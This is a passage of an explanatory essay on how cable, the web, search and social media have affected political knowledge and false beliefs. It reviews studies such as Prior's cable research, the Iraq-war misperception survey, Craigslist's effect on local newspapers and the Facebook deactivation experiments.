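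The model also fits a forum better than a newsroom, because the people in it share knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems, whereas reporters are paid to share it. AI companies could therefore sustain reporting by paying publishers for the right to use it, even if few readers visited the original articles. Padilla and colleagues suggest such payments, but expect them to work best for publishers with valuable material that is hard to find elsewhere. A small site whose facts are available on many other sites would have little bargaining power.

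Reddit, a discussion site, has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and its pages are among those that AI Overviews cite most. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study in which comments and the number of people commenting rose in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews, whereas Wikipedia's search traffic fell. They think Reddit's prominence in the overviews may explain the difference, so it isn't clear that a payment alone would have had this effect. A licence fee also goes to the publisher, so it doesn't encourage programmers who now ask chatbots for help to post their questions and solutions where others can find them.

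## From local newspapers and three networks to cable and the web

News publishers lost readers and advertising to new technology long before chatbots existed. In the 1960s, most Americans got their news from a local newspaper and one of three television networks. Cable television and then the web gave them far more choice. Some people feared that the new sources would leave the public less informed, as some now fear about chatbots. Researchers have had decades to look for the effects of cable and the web.

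### How a few newspapers and broadcasters reached almost everyone

By the 1960s, most American cities with a daily newspaper had only one. A newspaper has to pay its reporters whether it sells 10,000 copies or 50,000. The larger of two rivals could therefore spread its costs over more readers and offer advertisers a bigger audience, and the smaller one often closed.

Each area also had room for only a few television stations, because nearby stations interfere with each other if they use the same frequency. Because of this limit and the expense of making programmes, ABC, CBS and NBC supplied almost all American television news. According to Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), roughly 90% of people watching television on any given evening in the 1960s watched one of the three networks' newscasts. Many other countries had even less choice, because a public broadcaster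 ran all of their television. In Britain, the BBC had no competitor until 1955.

The editors at these few organisations decided which claims reached a large audience. Someone who thought the government was poisoning the water could print a newsletter, but had little chance of reaching millions. The American networks wanted as many viewers as possible, so they avoided opinions that would put many people off. Vox argues that this helped people agree on basic facts and trust mainstream institutions.

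The same arrangement could spread a mistake to almost everyone at once, which is known as correlated error. The networks relied heavily on politicians, military officers and other official sources. If officials were wrong or lying, a viewer who switched channels to check would hear the same false claim.

In August 1964, North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, the US government announced a second attack, which had never happened. President Lyndon Johnson said on television that he was ordering air strikes in response, and newspapers and broadcasters across the country reported the second attack as fact. Within three days, Congress had authorised Johnson to use military force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against. The commander at the scene had warned within hours that many of the reports of a second attack looked doubtful,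 and that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain them.

More news outlets would not necessarily have exposed the mistake, because none would have had a reporter on the ships. But they might have given more time to people who doubted the government's account.

### More choice and wider gaps in knowledge

The old system also taught people about politics when they weren't trying to learn, which researchers call incidental exposure. *News vs. Entertainment* (Prior, 2005) argues that most viewers first decided to watch television and then picked the best programme available. In a study from the early 1970s, 40% of people reported watching programmes because the channel was already on or because someone else wanted to see them. The networks all showed news at dinner time, so people who would have preferred a comedy watched the news and learned some politics.

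Cable let people who preferred comedy to news watch comedy instead, and let people who liked news watch it all day. Prior's theory is that this greater choice made people who liked news more knowledgeable and those who preferred comedy less so. This would explain why Americans' average political knowledge stayed about the same while the amount of available information grew enormously.

To test this, Prior surveyed 2,358 Americans in early 2002 and reached 1,650 of them again in April 2003. Respondents ranked their favourite kinds of television from a list of ten, including sitcoms, sport and news. In the second survey they answered 15 political questions, such as who was secretary of defense. Prior compared people with and without cable or satellite television and home internet access, adjusting for their scores on an earlier quiz, education, income and other traits.

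The table, calculated from Prior's published estimates, shows how having both cable and the internet changed the expected score compared with having neither.

| Where people ranked news | Share of people | Change in score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | +1.1 |
| Second | 11% | +0.6 |
| Third | 14% | +0.2 |
| Fourth | 17% | −0.3 |
| Outside the top four, but not disliked | 50% | −0.7 |
| Disliked | 3% | −1.2 |

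The average score fell by about a third of a question, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true change could be zero. That fits Prior's point that the gap in knowledge can grow while the average stays the same. Among people with both cable and the internet, those who liked news most scored about 27% higher than those who disliked it. The difference between the most and least educated people was only about 9%. Among people with neither cable nor the internet, liking news made little difference to scores.

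Voting followed the same pattern. For people who ranked news in their top three, having both cable and the internet raised the estimated chance of voting in the 2002 congressional elections from about 65% to 82%. For people who were indifferent to news or disliked it, having both lowered the chance from about 69% to 64%.

People chose whether to get cable, so the comparison isn't as strong as an experiment. Adjusting for earlier scores rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that news fans with cable already knew more before the study began. But people who were becoming more interested in politics for other reasons may have been more likely to have cable.

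The evidence is stronger for cable than for the internet. When Prior repeated the analysis with national election surveys from 1996 and 2000, the knowledge gap was again wider among people with cable, but not among those with internet access. These surveys measured people's tastes only roughly, by how often they watched the news and a few entertainment shows such as *Jeopardy*. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen note in *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, a study of 18 democracies, that researchers also disagree about whether greater choice widened gaps in other countries.

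Prior's quiz measured ignorance rather than false beliefs. Someone who watches a sitcom instead of the evening news may forget who runs the Senate without coming to believe anything false. Cable also may not have made people less interested in politics. Prior suggests that many of them were never very interested, and that news audiences in the 1960s and 1970s were large because there was little else to watch.

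### What Americans knew in 1989 and 2007

If cable and the web had made the public much better or worse informed, surveys from before and after they spread should show it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know* (2007) compares answers from both periods to nine identical or roughly comparable questions. Most of the earlier answers are from 1989, but those about Russia's president are from 1994 and those about John Poindexter are from 1990.

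| What people could name, identify or say | 1989 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vice president | 74% | 69% | −5 |
| The governor of their state | 74% | 66% | −8 |
| Russia's president | 47% | 36% | −11 |
| The US has a trade deficit | 81% | 68% | −13 |
| Which party controls the House | 68% | 76% | +8 |
| The chief justice is a conservative | 30% | 37% | +7 |
| The speaker of the House (Tom Foley; Nancy Pelosi) | 14% | 49% | +35 |
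| The defense secretary (Richard Cheney; Robert Gates) | 13% | 21% | +8 |
| An official on trial (John Poindexter; Scooter Libby) | 60% | 29% | −31 |

The average for all nine questions was 51% in the earlier surveys and 50% in 2007. The match is partly luck, because the result depends heavily on which people were in the news. Pelosi, for example, was the first woman to be speaker, and newspapers had just covered her party's victory extensively. Without the three questions that asked people to identify someone, the average for the other six fell from 62% to 59%. The trade deficit had also received more attention in 1989, when American politicians were worried about competition from Japan. Nine questions are too few to detect a modest change in what people know, but the results make a collapse or a great improvement unlikely.

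The average stayed flat over those 18 years even though Americans had become much better educated, which would be expected to raise it. Education was the best single predictor of scores in 2007. People with postgraduate degrees got about 17 of 23 questions right, compared with about eight for people who had not finished high school. Changes in the news may have cancelled out the benefit of more schooling, but the additional graduates may also have been less interested in politics than earlier graduates.

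Well-informed audiences used different technologies. About 54% of regular viewers of the comedy programmes *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* were in the top-scoring third, as were 54% of people who used major newspapers' websites, 53% of those who watched public television's *NewsHour* and 51% of viewers of *The O'Reilly Factor*, a talk show on Fox News. Among regular viewers of Fox News as a whole, 35% were in the top third, the same as for the country. So two audiences of the same cable channel could differ more than the audiences of a website and a television programme. These figures can't show how much anyone learned from a programme, because people who already follow politics closely are more likely to choose some programmes than others.

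The surveys are also better at measuring ignorance than misperception. When Pew Research Center asked people to name Russia's president, 36% said Vladimir Putin, 61% said they didn't know and only 3% gave a wrong name. In a separate survey that offered a choice of names, 60% picked Putin, but 22% picked someone else or said it was none of the people listed. If people knew as little as before but believed more falsehoods, their scores could have stayed much the same.

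### False beliefs about the Iraq war

In *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, Kull, Ramsay and Lewis (2003) asked Americans in the summer of 2003 about three false claims that, if true, would have helped to justify the invasion: that US forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, that they had found clear evidence that Saddam Hussein worked closely with al-Qaeda, and that most people in the world had favoured the war. Of the 1,362 people who answered all three questions, 60% believed at least one of the claims.

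The share varied greatly with people's main source of news.

| Main source of news | Believed at least one of the three | Evidence of al-Qaeda link found | Weapons found | World favoured the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 80% | 67% | 33% | 35% |
| CBS | 71% | 56% | 23% | 28% |
| ABC | 61% | 45% | 19% | 27% |
| CNN | 55% | 48% | 20% | 24% |
| NBC | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% |
| Newspapers and magazines | 47% | 40% | 17% | 17% |
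| Public radio and television (NPR, PBS) | 23% | 16% | 11% | 5% |

People choose their news, so the audiences may have differed to begin with. According to Pew Research Center, 41% of Fox News viewers were Republicans around this time, compared with 30% of all Americans, and supporters of President George W. Bush had good reason to want the claims to be true. Kull and colleagues adjusted for voting intention, party, education, age, sex, income and how closely people followed the news. Planning to vote for Bush was the strongest predictor, multiplying the odds of holding at least one of the false beliefs by 3.7. But relying on Fox still multiplied the odds by 2.1, and relying on CBS by 2.3. Relying on public broadcasting divided them by 3.8, although only 91 people in the study relied on it.

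In These Times' *The More You Watch …* reports that, on average, 54% of Republicans who relied on Fox held each false belief, compared with 32% of those who relied on public broadcasting, a group that must have been tiny.

These adjustments make it more likely that the coverage itself mattered, but two people who both plan to vote for Bush may still differ in how strongly they support the war, and the stronger supporter may be more likely to watch Fox. Kull and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern does not prove that news sources caused the false beliefs.

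Their figures for attention have the same problem. Among Fox viewers, belief in the al-Qaeda evidence rose from 42% of those who did not follow the news about Iraq at all to 80% of those who followed it very closely. Among people who relied on newspapers and magazines, belief was lower for those who followed the news very closely. Fox may have misled the viewers who paid the most attention, or those viewers may already have been the war's strongest supporters.

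The questions also favoured some audiences. All three falsehoods supported the case for war, so people who opposed it would tend to do well even if they were no better at judging evidence. A fairer test would have included some falsehoods that appealed to the war's opponents.

Viewers of CBS, one of the three old networks, did about as badly as viewers of Fox, while viewers of CNN, a cable channel, did about as well as those of NBC. These results don't fit a simple account in which cable replaced accurate news with propaganda. Partisan cable news also has a limited audience. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports Prior's estimate that it reaches only 10% to 15% of American voters.

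Official falsehoods still reached much of the public, as they had in 1964. On 30 May 2003, Bush said of the banned weapons, "We found them", and *The Washington Post* reported his claim in a front-page headline. Kull and colleagues also suggest that ordinary news judgement misled people. Possible discoveries of weapons made headlines, but editors gave much less prominence to the news that they had come to nothing. Someone who saw only the headlines could reasonably have concluded that at least one of the discoveries was real. The main change from 1964 was that people could now find sources whose audiences mostly rejected the falsehoods, although few people relied on those sources.

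### When newspapers lose money or gain a rival

Craigslist gave researchers a way to separate the effect of local news from the effect of who chooses to read it. The website, where people can post most small ads for free, opened in San Francisco in 1995 and later spread from city to city. It took money from American local newspapers, which reduced what they could afford to print. Because Craigslist carried no news, it didn't give their readers another source of it.

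Craigslist reached different counties at different times between 1995 and 2009. *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) compares newspapers before and after it arrived with newspapers in places it had not yet reached. The paper also compares newspapers that had depended heavily on classified ads with those that had not. If Craigslist caused the changes, the newspapers that depended on classified ads should have suffered more.

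In a 2021 draft, Djourelova and colleagues estimated that newspapers cut about 6% of the jobs in the study after Craigslist arrived, and that newspapers dependent on classified ads cut about 14%. Editors who covered politics were the most likely to lose their jobs, while those who covered sport and entertainment were largely unaffected. Butts (2025) reports in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* that newspapers mentioned candidates in local congressional races 12% less often. Political reporting is expensive, and classified ads had helped to pay for it even though few readers bought the paper for it.

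Readership then fell, particularly among people who were very interested in politics. Voters became less likely to split their votes between parties, and ideologically extreme candidates did better. Martin told Butts that with less coverage, voters in party primaries found it harder to tell moderates from extremists. He also believes that people who didn't care about politics lost out, because they used to come across political stories beside the articles they had bought the paper to read. This was a print version of the incidental exposure that Prior described.

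The study provides good evidence that losing advertising reduced political reporting, but weaker evidence that it made people's beliefs less accurate, because Djourelova and colleagues measured votes, not what voters knew about the candidates. Some readers may also have left for other reasons, such as higher prices. Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, found that newspapers hit by Craigslist raised their subscription prices, although the 2021 draft found no significant change. Ewing (2025), in *Changes in the News Industry and its Impact on Local News Production*, provides more direct evidence about knowledge. When investment firms bought newspapers, the papers covered less local politics and more sport and national politics, and Ewing found that citizens' knowledge declined.

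Evidence from France suggests that a town with two newspapers may know less than a town with one. *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition* (Cagé, 2017) compared French counties where a new local newspaper opened between 1944 and 2014 with similar counties where none did. Where one opened, the existing newspapers lost nearly 20% of their circulation and ended up with 19% to 35% fewer journalists. The total number of journalists in the county did not rise, because some moved to the new paper.

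The same number of reporters then produced two newspapers, and much of their work overlapped. Two reporters might attend the same council meeting, leaving nobody to read the council's contracts. In more recent data, an additional newspaper reduced the share of space given to public affairs and other hard news by 9% to 13%, and turnout in local elections fell slightly, by about 0.3 percentage points.

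The harm from competition seems to depend on how alike the readers are. The published version, *Media competition, information provision and political participation* (2019), reports that in recent decades the effects were stronger in counties where people were more alike and small in more diverse ones. Where readers differ, a second newspaper can serve people the first one neglected instead of taking its customers.

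Competition had better results in Italy. *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2013) studied medium-sized and large Italian cities from 1993 to 2010 and found that a new newspaper raised turnout in municipal elections and made city governments more efficient. Cities that already had a newspaper benefited too. Neither study tested what readers knew, and newspapers don't choose where to open at random. Together, the studies suggest that a new source helps when it pays for more reporting and can do harm when it mainly divides the existing money. Chatbots seem closer to Craigslist than to a new Italian newspaper, because they can take business from publishers without doing any reporting of their own.

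### Wikipedia against an encyclopedia with editors

The web also let people publish without a gatekeeper. Wikipedia, an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, seemed likely to spread mistakes. In December 2005 the journal *Nature* tested this by sending experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. It received 42 usable reviews.

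The experts found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in the Wikipedia articles, or about four per article, and 123 in *Britannica*'s, or about three per article. Each encyclopedia also had four serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. The pair of articles on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev had the most errors, with 19 in Wikipedia and eight in *Britannica*. Some of these were minor, such as calling him the 14th child in his family instead of the 13th.

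*Britannica* demanded a retraction. It objected to a headline that said Wikipedia "comes close", since Wikipedia had about a third more errors. It also complained that *Nature* had used some material from its yearbook and student encyclopedia, and had not checked whether the experts' criticisms were right. *Nature* (2006) replied that it had compared what the two websites offered on each topic, and in a few cases had sent excerpts from both encyclopedias to make the lengths comparable. It agreed that some criticisms might be wrong, but argued that this applied equally to both encyclopedias because the experts did not know which one each entry came from. It also noted that *Britannica* had disputed fewer than half of the points.

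Hiding the source was a good defence against bias, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about unchecked criticisms, because mistakes that affect both encyclopedias equally make them look more alike than they are. If the experts had wrongly criticised each one 40 times (an invented figure), the real totals would be 122 and 83, and Wikipedia would have nearly 50% more errors instead of about 30%.

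Even so, the results are evidence against the fear that an encyclopedia without professional editors would be full of nonsense, at least in science. They are weaker evidence about articles on politics or living people, where more editors have a reason to mislead. One Wikipedia article had falsely suggested that a former assistant to Robert Kennedy might have been involved in Kennedy's assassination. For most readers, the realistic alternative to Wikipedia was another website or not looking the question up at all, rather than *Britannica*, so a free encyclopedia with four errors per article can easily leave them better informed.

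### Searching the web to check a story

With fewer gatekeepers, people have to do more of the checking themselves, and guides to spotting false news often recommend searching online. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in the five experiments cited in *The Decision to Verify*. American participants judged popular articles, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct.

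In the first and fifth experiments, participants were randomly assigned to search or not. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to or subtracted from the share of judgements that rated an article true. The last column shows the change in discernment.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles | Difference |
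|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers against non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. As 1, with browsing recorded | +10.7 | +15 | about +4 |

Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments, but it also tended to increase belief in true ones. In the two experiments with random assignment, discernment rose by amounts small enough to be due to chance. It fell in the other three, but these had no group that judged an article twice without searching, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the article again.

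The experiments therefore show that searching can strengthen a false belief, but not that it makes people less accurate overall. Searching seems to have raised both *a* and *w* in the opening formula, the chances of accepting a right and a wrong claim. Since most of the news people read is true, this could even make them more accurate overall. But people probably search more often when a story seems suspicious, so the stories they check may be false much more often than the news they usually read.

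The fifth experiment suggests why searching so often increases belief in false articles. A browser extension recorded each person's Google results. People who searched for a false article saw at least one unreliable news site 38% of the time, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people for whom unreliable sites made up at least a tenth of the results, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. This pattern is consistent with data voids, where false stories have little competition. But people chose their own search terms, so those who got unreliable results may also have been more inclined to believe the story.

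Searches that copied wording from a false article often returned unreliable sites. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. None of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those that included "engineered" did, because reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search for the headline or address.

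Searching does not always strengthen false beliefs. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a study of misleading videos, 104 people gave the content an average credibility score of 2.2 before searching online and 1.9 afterwards. The study was much smaller and tested videos instead of new articles. The comparison suggests that advice to search should also explain what to search for. Someone checking the famine story would have done better to look up food supplies than to paste in the headline.

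## Social media and the accuracy of what people believe

On social media, people see what their friends post and what the platform's software selects, including many claims they would never have looked for, whereas people searching the web choose the subject. Researchers have tested social media's effect on beliefs more directly than they could test cable television's, because they can pay people to leave a platform for a few weeks.

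### How the feed changed the news

On Facebook, YouTube or TikTok, anyone can publish without an editor's approval. The platform ranks posts for each user, largely by how likely that person is to watch, click, comment or share. Suppose a reporter posts an accurate account of a school's budget, and a neighbour posts a false rumour that the head teacher stole the money. If the rumour attracts more angry comments, the software will probably show it to more people.

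People also get news from acquaintances and personalities. About 46% of people get some news from online creators, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Only 3% rely on creators alone, and people who follow creators use more traditional media than the average person.

On WhatsApp, people forward messages from chat to chat, so a video can pass through dozens of groups without any sign of who made it.

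Ranking by engagement can promote lower-quality news because users tend to engage with it more. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of millions of posts on seven platforms. When the same person shared news from better and worse sources, other users tended to engage more with the worse ones. Because the study compared posts by the same person, the difference can't be explained by people who share poor sources having more followers. But engagement doesn't show that users believed the news, since some may have commented to object.

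In 2026, social media and video platforms overtook television and publishers' own sites and apps as the most widely used source of news across the Reuters Institute's 48 markets. Their share was 54%, slightly below the 56% that Tobitt gives for 2021, so they moved ahead because the older sources lost so many users.

However, people now depend more on the platforms. The share who call them their main source of news rose from 22% to 30% in five years, and 12% now use no other source, twice the share in 2020. Much of the news they see there still comes from established publishers.

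### Who sees false stories

False stories can spread quickly without reaching most people. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found in a 2018 study of Twitter that false stories spread further and faster than true ones. They studied stories that fact-checkers had investigated, so the result may not apply to ordinary news, which fact-checkers rarely examine.

Grinberg and colleagues studied what individual Twitter users saw during the 2016 US election, and Guess, Nyhan and Reifler studied people's web browsing. Both teams found that a small minority of people accounted for most of the exposure to false or untrustworthy news. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) summarises the research as showing that most political content on social media comes from major news outlets, but a small share of users see a lot of false content.

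These studies measured exposure, so they can't show how many people believed what they saw. The minority who saw the most false stories may have sought them out because they already believed something similar.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation reduced both their knowledge of the news and their political polarisation, but the main findings did not include any fall in false beliefs.

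The 2020 experiment was much larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. The others received $25 to stay off for one week, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

Allcott and colleagues tested whether people knew where the candidates stood, which recent events had happened, and which widely shared claims were true. Those who left Facebook scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on recent events. For example, they were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court and more likely to believe a made-up report that Donald Trump had stopped holding rallies because of COVID-19.

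They did slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, by 0.042 standard deviations. The improvement came entirely from weaker belief in three falsehoods: that Hunter Biden's laptop proved his father took bribes, that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots, and that Joe Biden was a paedophile. Belief in true claims did not change, so people had not just become more cynical.

The loss of news knowledge is well established, but the gain in discernment could be due to chance. The gain was statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Testing many outcomes makes it likely that some will appear significant by chance.

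Both effects were small. In the comparison group, college graduates outscored other people by 0.54 standard deviations on knowledge of recent events and by 0.57 on telling true claims from false ones. Leaving Facebook lowered people's news knowledge by about a fifth of the first gap, and may have improved their discernment by less than a tenth of the second.

People who left Facebook lost knowledge partly because they did not replace it with news. They had been spending about 43 minutes a day on its mobile app, and they now spent about ten more minutes a day on other social media, including Instagram, and only one more minute on news apps. They also reported getting less political information from television and online news outlets, perhaps because Facebook had been showing them those outlets' stories. So Facebook had been providing some of the incidental exposure that Prior thought viewers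 lost when they got cable.

Leaving Instagram had no clear effect on overall knowledge. People use Instagram more for pictures than for political news, so those who left may have seen less news and less misinformation there to begin with.

The effect of Facebook on a few people could be larger than the average. If the whole improvement in discernment came from the 5% of users who saw the most false stories (an invented share), their scores would have risen by 0.84 standard deviations, more than the gap between graduates and others. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, but one would expect a small average effect if most users rarely see false stories.

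The participants were also unusual. Only about one in 530 of the 10.6 million Facebook users whom Meta invited were in the main analysis. Allcott and colleagues weighted the results to resemble Facebook's users, but people who refuse to leave Facebook for $150 may depend on it more for news. Meta helped run the study, though it could not block publication and did not pay the academic researchers.

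### Changing what people see

In other experiments during the 2020 election, researchers changed people's feeds while they stayed on the platforms. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists three that tested common explanations of how feeds mislead people.

One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025) point out in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* that this increased exposure to untrustworthy and extreme sources. Political knowledge did not clearly change. Ranking by engagement may therefore favour sensational posts and still filter out some of the worst sources.

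In a second experiment, described in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed reshared posts from users' feeds. Users saw less material from untrustworthy sources, but also less political news overall. Their news knowledge fell, while their political opinions did not detectably change. A third experiment reduced posts from like-minded people and pages, without measurably changing belief in false claims.

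*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political adverts from people's feeds for six weeks before the same election had no detectable effect on what they knew.

Researchers reduced the number of false stories people saw on WhatsApp, but this did not make people better at judging whether such stories were true. *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes the experiment, which involved more than 700 Brazilians before the 2022 presidential election. Some turned off automatic downloads of pictures, videos and audio for three weeks and agreed not to open those files. Everyone then read four true and four false headlines, and reported which they had seen before and which they believed.

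Limiting WhatsApp in this way reduced people's recall of the false stories by 0.38 standard deviations, and their recall of the true ones by considerably less. On average, however, they were no better at judging which stories were true. People can reject a rumour when they first hear it, so seeing it less often needn't change what they believe.

The average again hid differences between groups. People who had been receiving political messages several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received them became worse. With 700 participants and eight headlines, these differences could easily be due to chance. But they would make sense if most of what heavy users stopped receiving was rumours, while light users lost one of their few sources of political news.

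A follow-up before elections in India, South Africa and Brazil in 2024 had a similar average result. People either avoided pictures and videos on WhatsApp or limited their use of the app to a few minutes a day. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* reports that they saw less misinformation but kept up less well with political news. *Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) reports that the 2,220 people who finished the study were no better at judging what was true.

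Adding good sources may improve the accuracy of people's beliefs more than removing bad ones. Altay and colleagues asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks, either from news organisations or about cooking, cinema or art. Compared with the others, the news group answered 0.12 more questions correctly on a current affairs quiz, and their discernment improved by 0.06 standard deviations.

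The news group improved because they believed more true stories, while their belief in false ones did not detectably change. Leaving Facebook had the opposite pattern, if its effect on discernment was real. So someone who wants to be well informed might do best to stay on a platform and change whom they follow. But they may not notice any benefit, because the news group did not feel better informed.

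This benefit was small, and the researchers had chosen reliable outlets. A user who picks their own two accounts might choose partisan commentators. A longer experiment in South Africa provided corrections instead of general news. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, Bowles, Croke and colleagues encouraged people to read or listen to fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, and found that they became better at telling true information from false.

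### Whether conspiracy beliefs have grown

If social media had made people believe more falsehoods, an increase in belief in conspiracy theories would be one of the first signs to look for. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, tested for an increase by repeating old survey questions word for word. Of 46 conspiracy theories and related false claims, belief rose significantly for seven, fell for 17 and did not clearly change for 22. Most Americans nonetheless think that belief in conspiracy theories has increased.

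Many of the earlier polls were only a year or two old, so they can't show what people believed before social media. The table gives the ten comparisons that start before 2010.

| Belief | Earlier poll | May 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one person was involved in killing President Kennedy | 50% (1966) | 56% | +6 |
| The government faked the Moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% | +4 |
| The government is hiding evidence of UFOs or alien visits | 49% (1996) | 50% | +1 |
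| AIDS is a way of destroying minorities | 16% (1995) | 15% | −1 |
| A conspiracy killed Robert Kennedy | 48% (1981) | 43% | −5 |
| Roosevelt knew of the plan to attack Pearl Harbor | 31% (1991) | 19% | −12 |
| The police conspired to frame O.J. Simpson | 34% (1995) | 11% | −23 |
| A conspiracy killed Martin Luther King | 59% (1981) | 33% | −26 |
| There is a national conspiracy to kill police | 44% (1970) | 16% | −28 |
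| Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran over the hostages | 43% (1991) | 12% | −31 |

These figures exaggerate the decline in conspiracy beliefs. Pollsters ask about a theory when people are talking about it, and belief can fall later because people forget the events involved, as many have forgotten the hostages in Iran. If new theories replace the old ones, belief in every old theory could fall while the public remains just as credulous. Uscinski and colleagues checked for this and found that theories pollsters began asking about more recently tended to start with fewer believers. But pollsters may also have begun asking about more obscure theories.

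Asking about conspiracies in general avoids the problem of fading events. In eight surveys between 2012 and 2021, Americans rated their agreement with statements such as "Much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places." Average agreement rose slightly between 2012 and 2016, then fell back. In six European countries, the only significant increase among 35 comparisons between 2016 and 2018 was in Holocaust denial in Sweden, which rose from 1% to 3%. Social media were already common when both sets of surveys began, so the results can't rule out an earlier rise.

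The American data end in May 2021. In more recent polls, KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that belief in four vaccine myths also changed little between June 2023 and June 2026. Fewer than one in ten adults called any of them "definitely true", while at least half chose "probably true" or "probably false". As in the Swiss survey about immigration, many of the wrong answers may be guesses.

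Together, these trends are good evidence against a large, general increase in conspiracy beliefs during the 2010s. They are weaker evidence about the effect of social media, because something else, such as rising education, could have been reducing those beliefs at the same time. They do not cover ordinary political falsehoods, such as inflated crime figures. A belief can also do more damage without becoming more common if the people who hold it find one another and organise.

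### Whether platforms mislead people or reveal what they think

Many critics think social media have made the public more misinformed. They argue that companies design feeds to hold attention, which rewards sensational and divisive posts, so creators produce more of them. As a result, they say, people who would otherwise have held reasonable views come to believe falsehoods and vote accordingly. *Yes, Social Media Really is Undermining Democracy* (Haidt, 2022) is a prominent statement of the wider case against the platforms.

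The philosopher Dan Williams disputes this in Public Seminar's *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy?* (2025). He argues that platforms mostly reveal already popular views that editors had kept out of mainstream discussion. A conspiracy theorist who once complained to a few friends now has a large audience, and educated people who had never encountered such views assume the platform created them.

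Williams cites Uscinski's research as evidence that these beliefs are old. He also cites Laurenz Guenther's work in Europe, which found that on cultural issues such as immigration, the average voter is as far from the average member of parliament as the average conservative member is from the average socialist one. Editors who shared the politicians' outlook would have given little space to opinions that many voters held. Once those opinions appeared online, people saw how many others agreed, and politicians learned that they could win votes by expressing them.

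Williams thinks editors often excluded such views for good reason, and that populist movements which benefit from their popularity are a danger to democracy. He also accepts that engagement-based ranking makes popular content worse than it would otherwise be. He and the critics disagree about how much of the harm would remain if companies fixed their algorithms. Better ranking could help a lot if the critics are right, but Williams's argument implies that a feed that gives people what they want will still be full of falsehoods.

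His argument is more convincing about opinions than about facts. Wanting less immigration is not a misperception, so a newspaper that ignored people who wanted it was not protecting anyone from an error. But someone who already wants less immigration may come to believe, falsely and only because of social media, that immigrants commit most murders in their city. The platform would then have revealed an existing opinion and supplied a false belief to support it.

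When platforms reveal a belief, they can also spread it. A person who privately suspects that a vaccine is dangerous may become sure of it after seeing ten thousand people agree. Williams says that platforms "normalise" ideas as well as reveal them, so his account is consistent with some changes in belief, though these start from what people already find plausible.

To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to measure three things before and after a platform arrives: what people believe when they answer anonymously, how many others they think agree with them, and what they are willing to say in public. If platforms mainly mislead people, more people should endorse false claims anonymously, including people who had no earlier sympathy for them. If they mainly reveal existing views, anonymous answers should stay about the same, but people should think that more others agree with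 them and be more willing to speak publicly.

The evidence is mixed. Conspiracy beliefs have stayed flat over time, and the chronological feed did not improve what people saw or knew. Both findings favour Williams. The 2020 deactivation experiment tentatively favours his critics, because people who left Facebook for five weeks believed less in three prominent falsehoods. If Facebook only revealed what people already thought, leaving it should not have changed their answers.

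Both accounts may be right about different people, since a platform may have little effect on most users and a large one on those already inclined to believe its false stories. *Don't Talk to Strangers* reports on a two-round survey of Brazilian internet users during the pandemic. Most media habits had no relationship with whether people became more misinformed between rounds. But those who belonged to WhatsApp groups with strangers did become more misinformed, as did supporters of President Jair Bolsonaro who got news from WhatsApp and Facebook. People chose their groups and their politics, so the survey can't show whether using the platforms caused the change.

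### Why short experiments miss effects on a whole society

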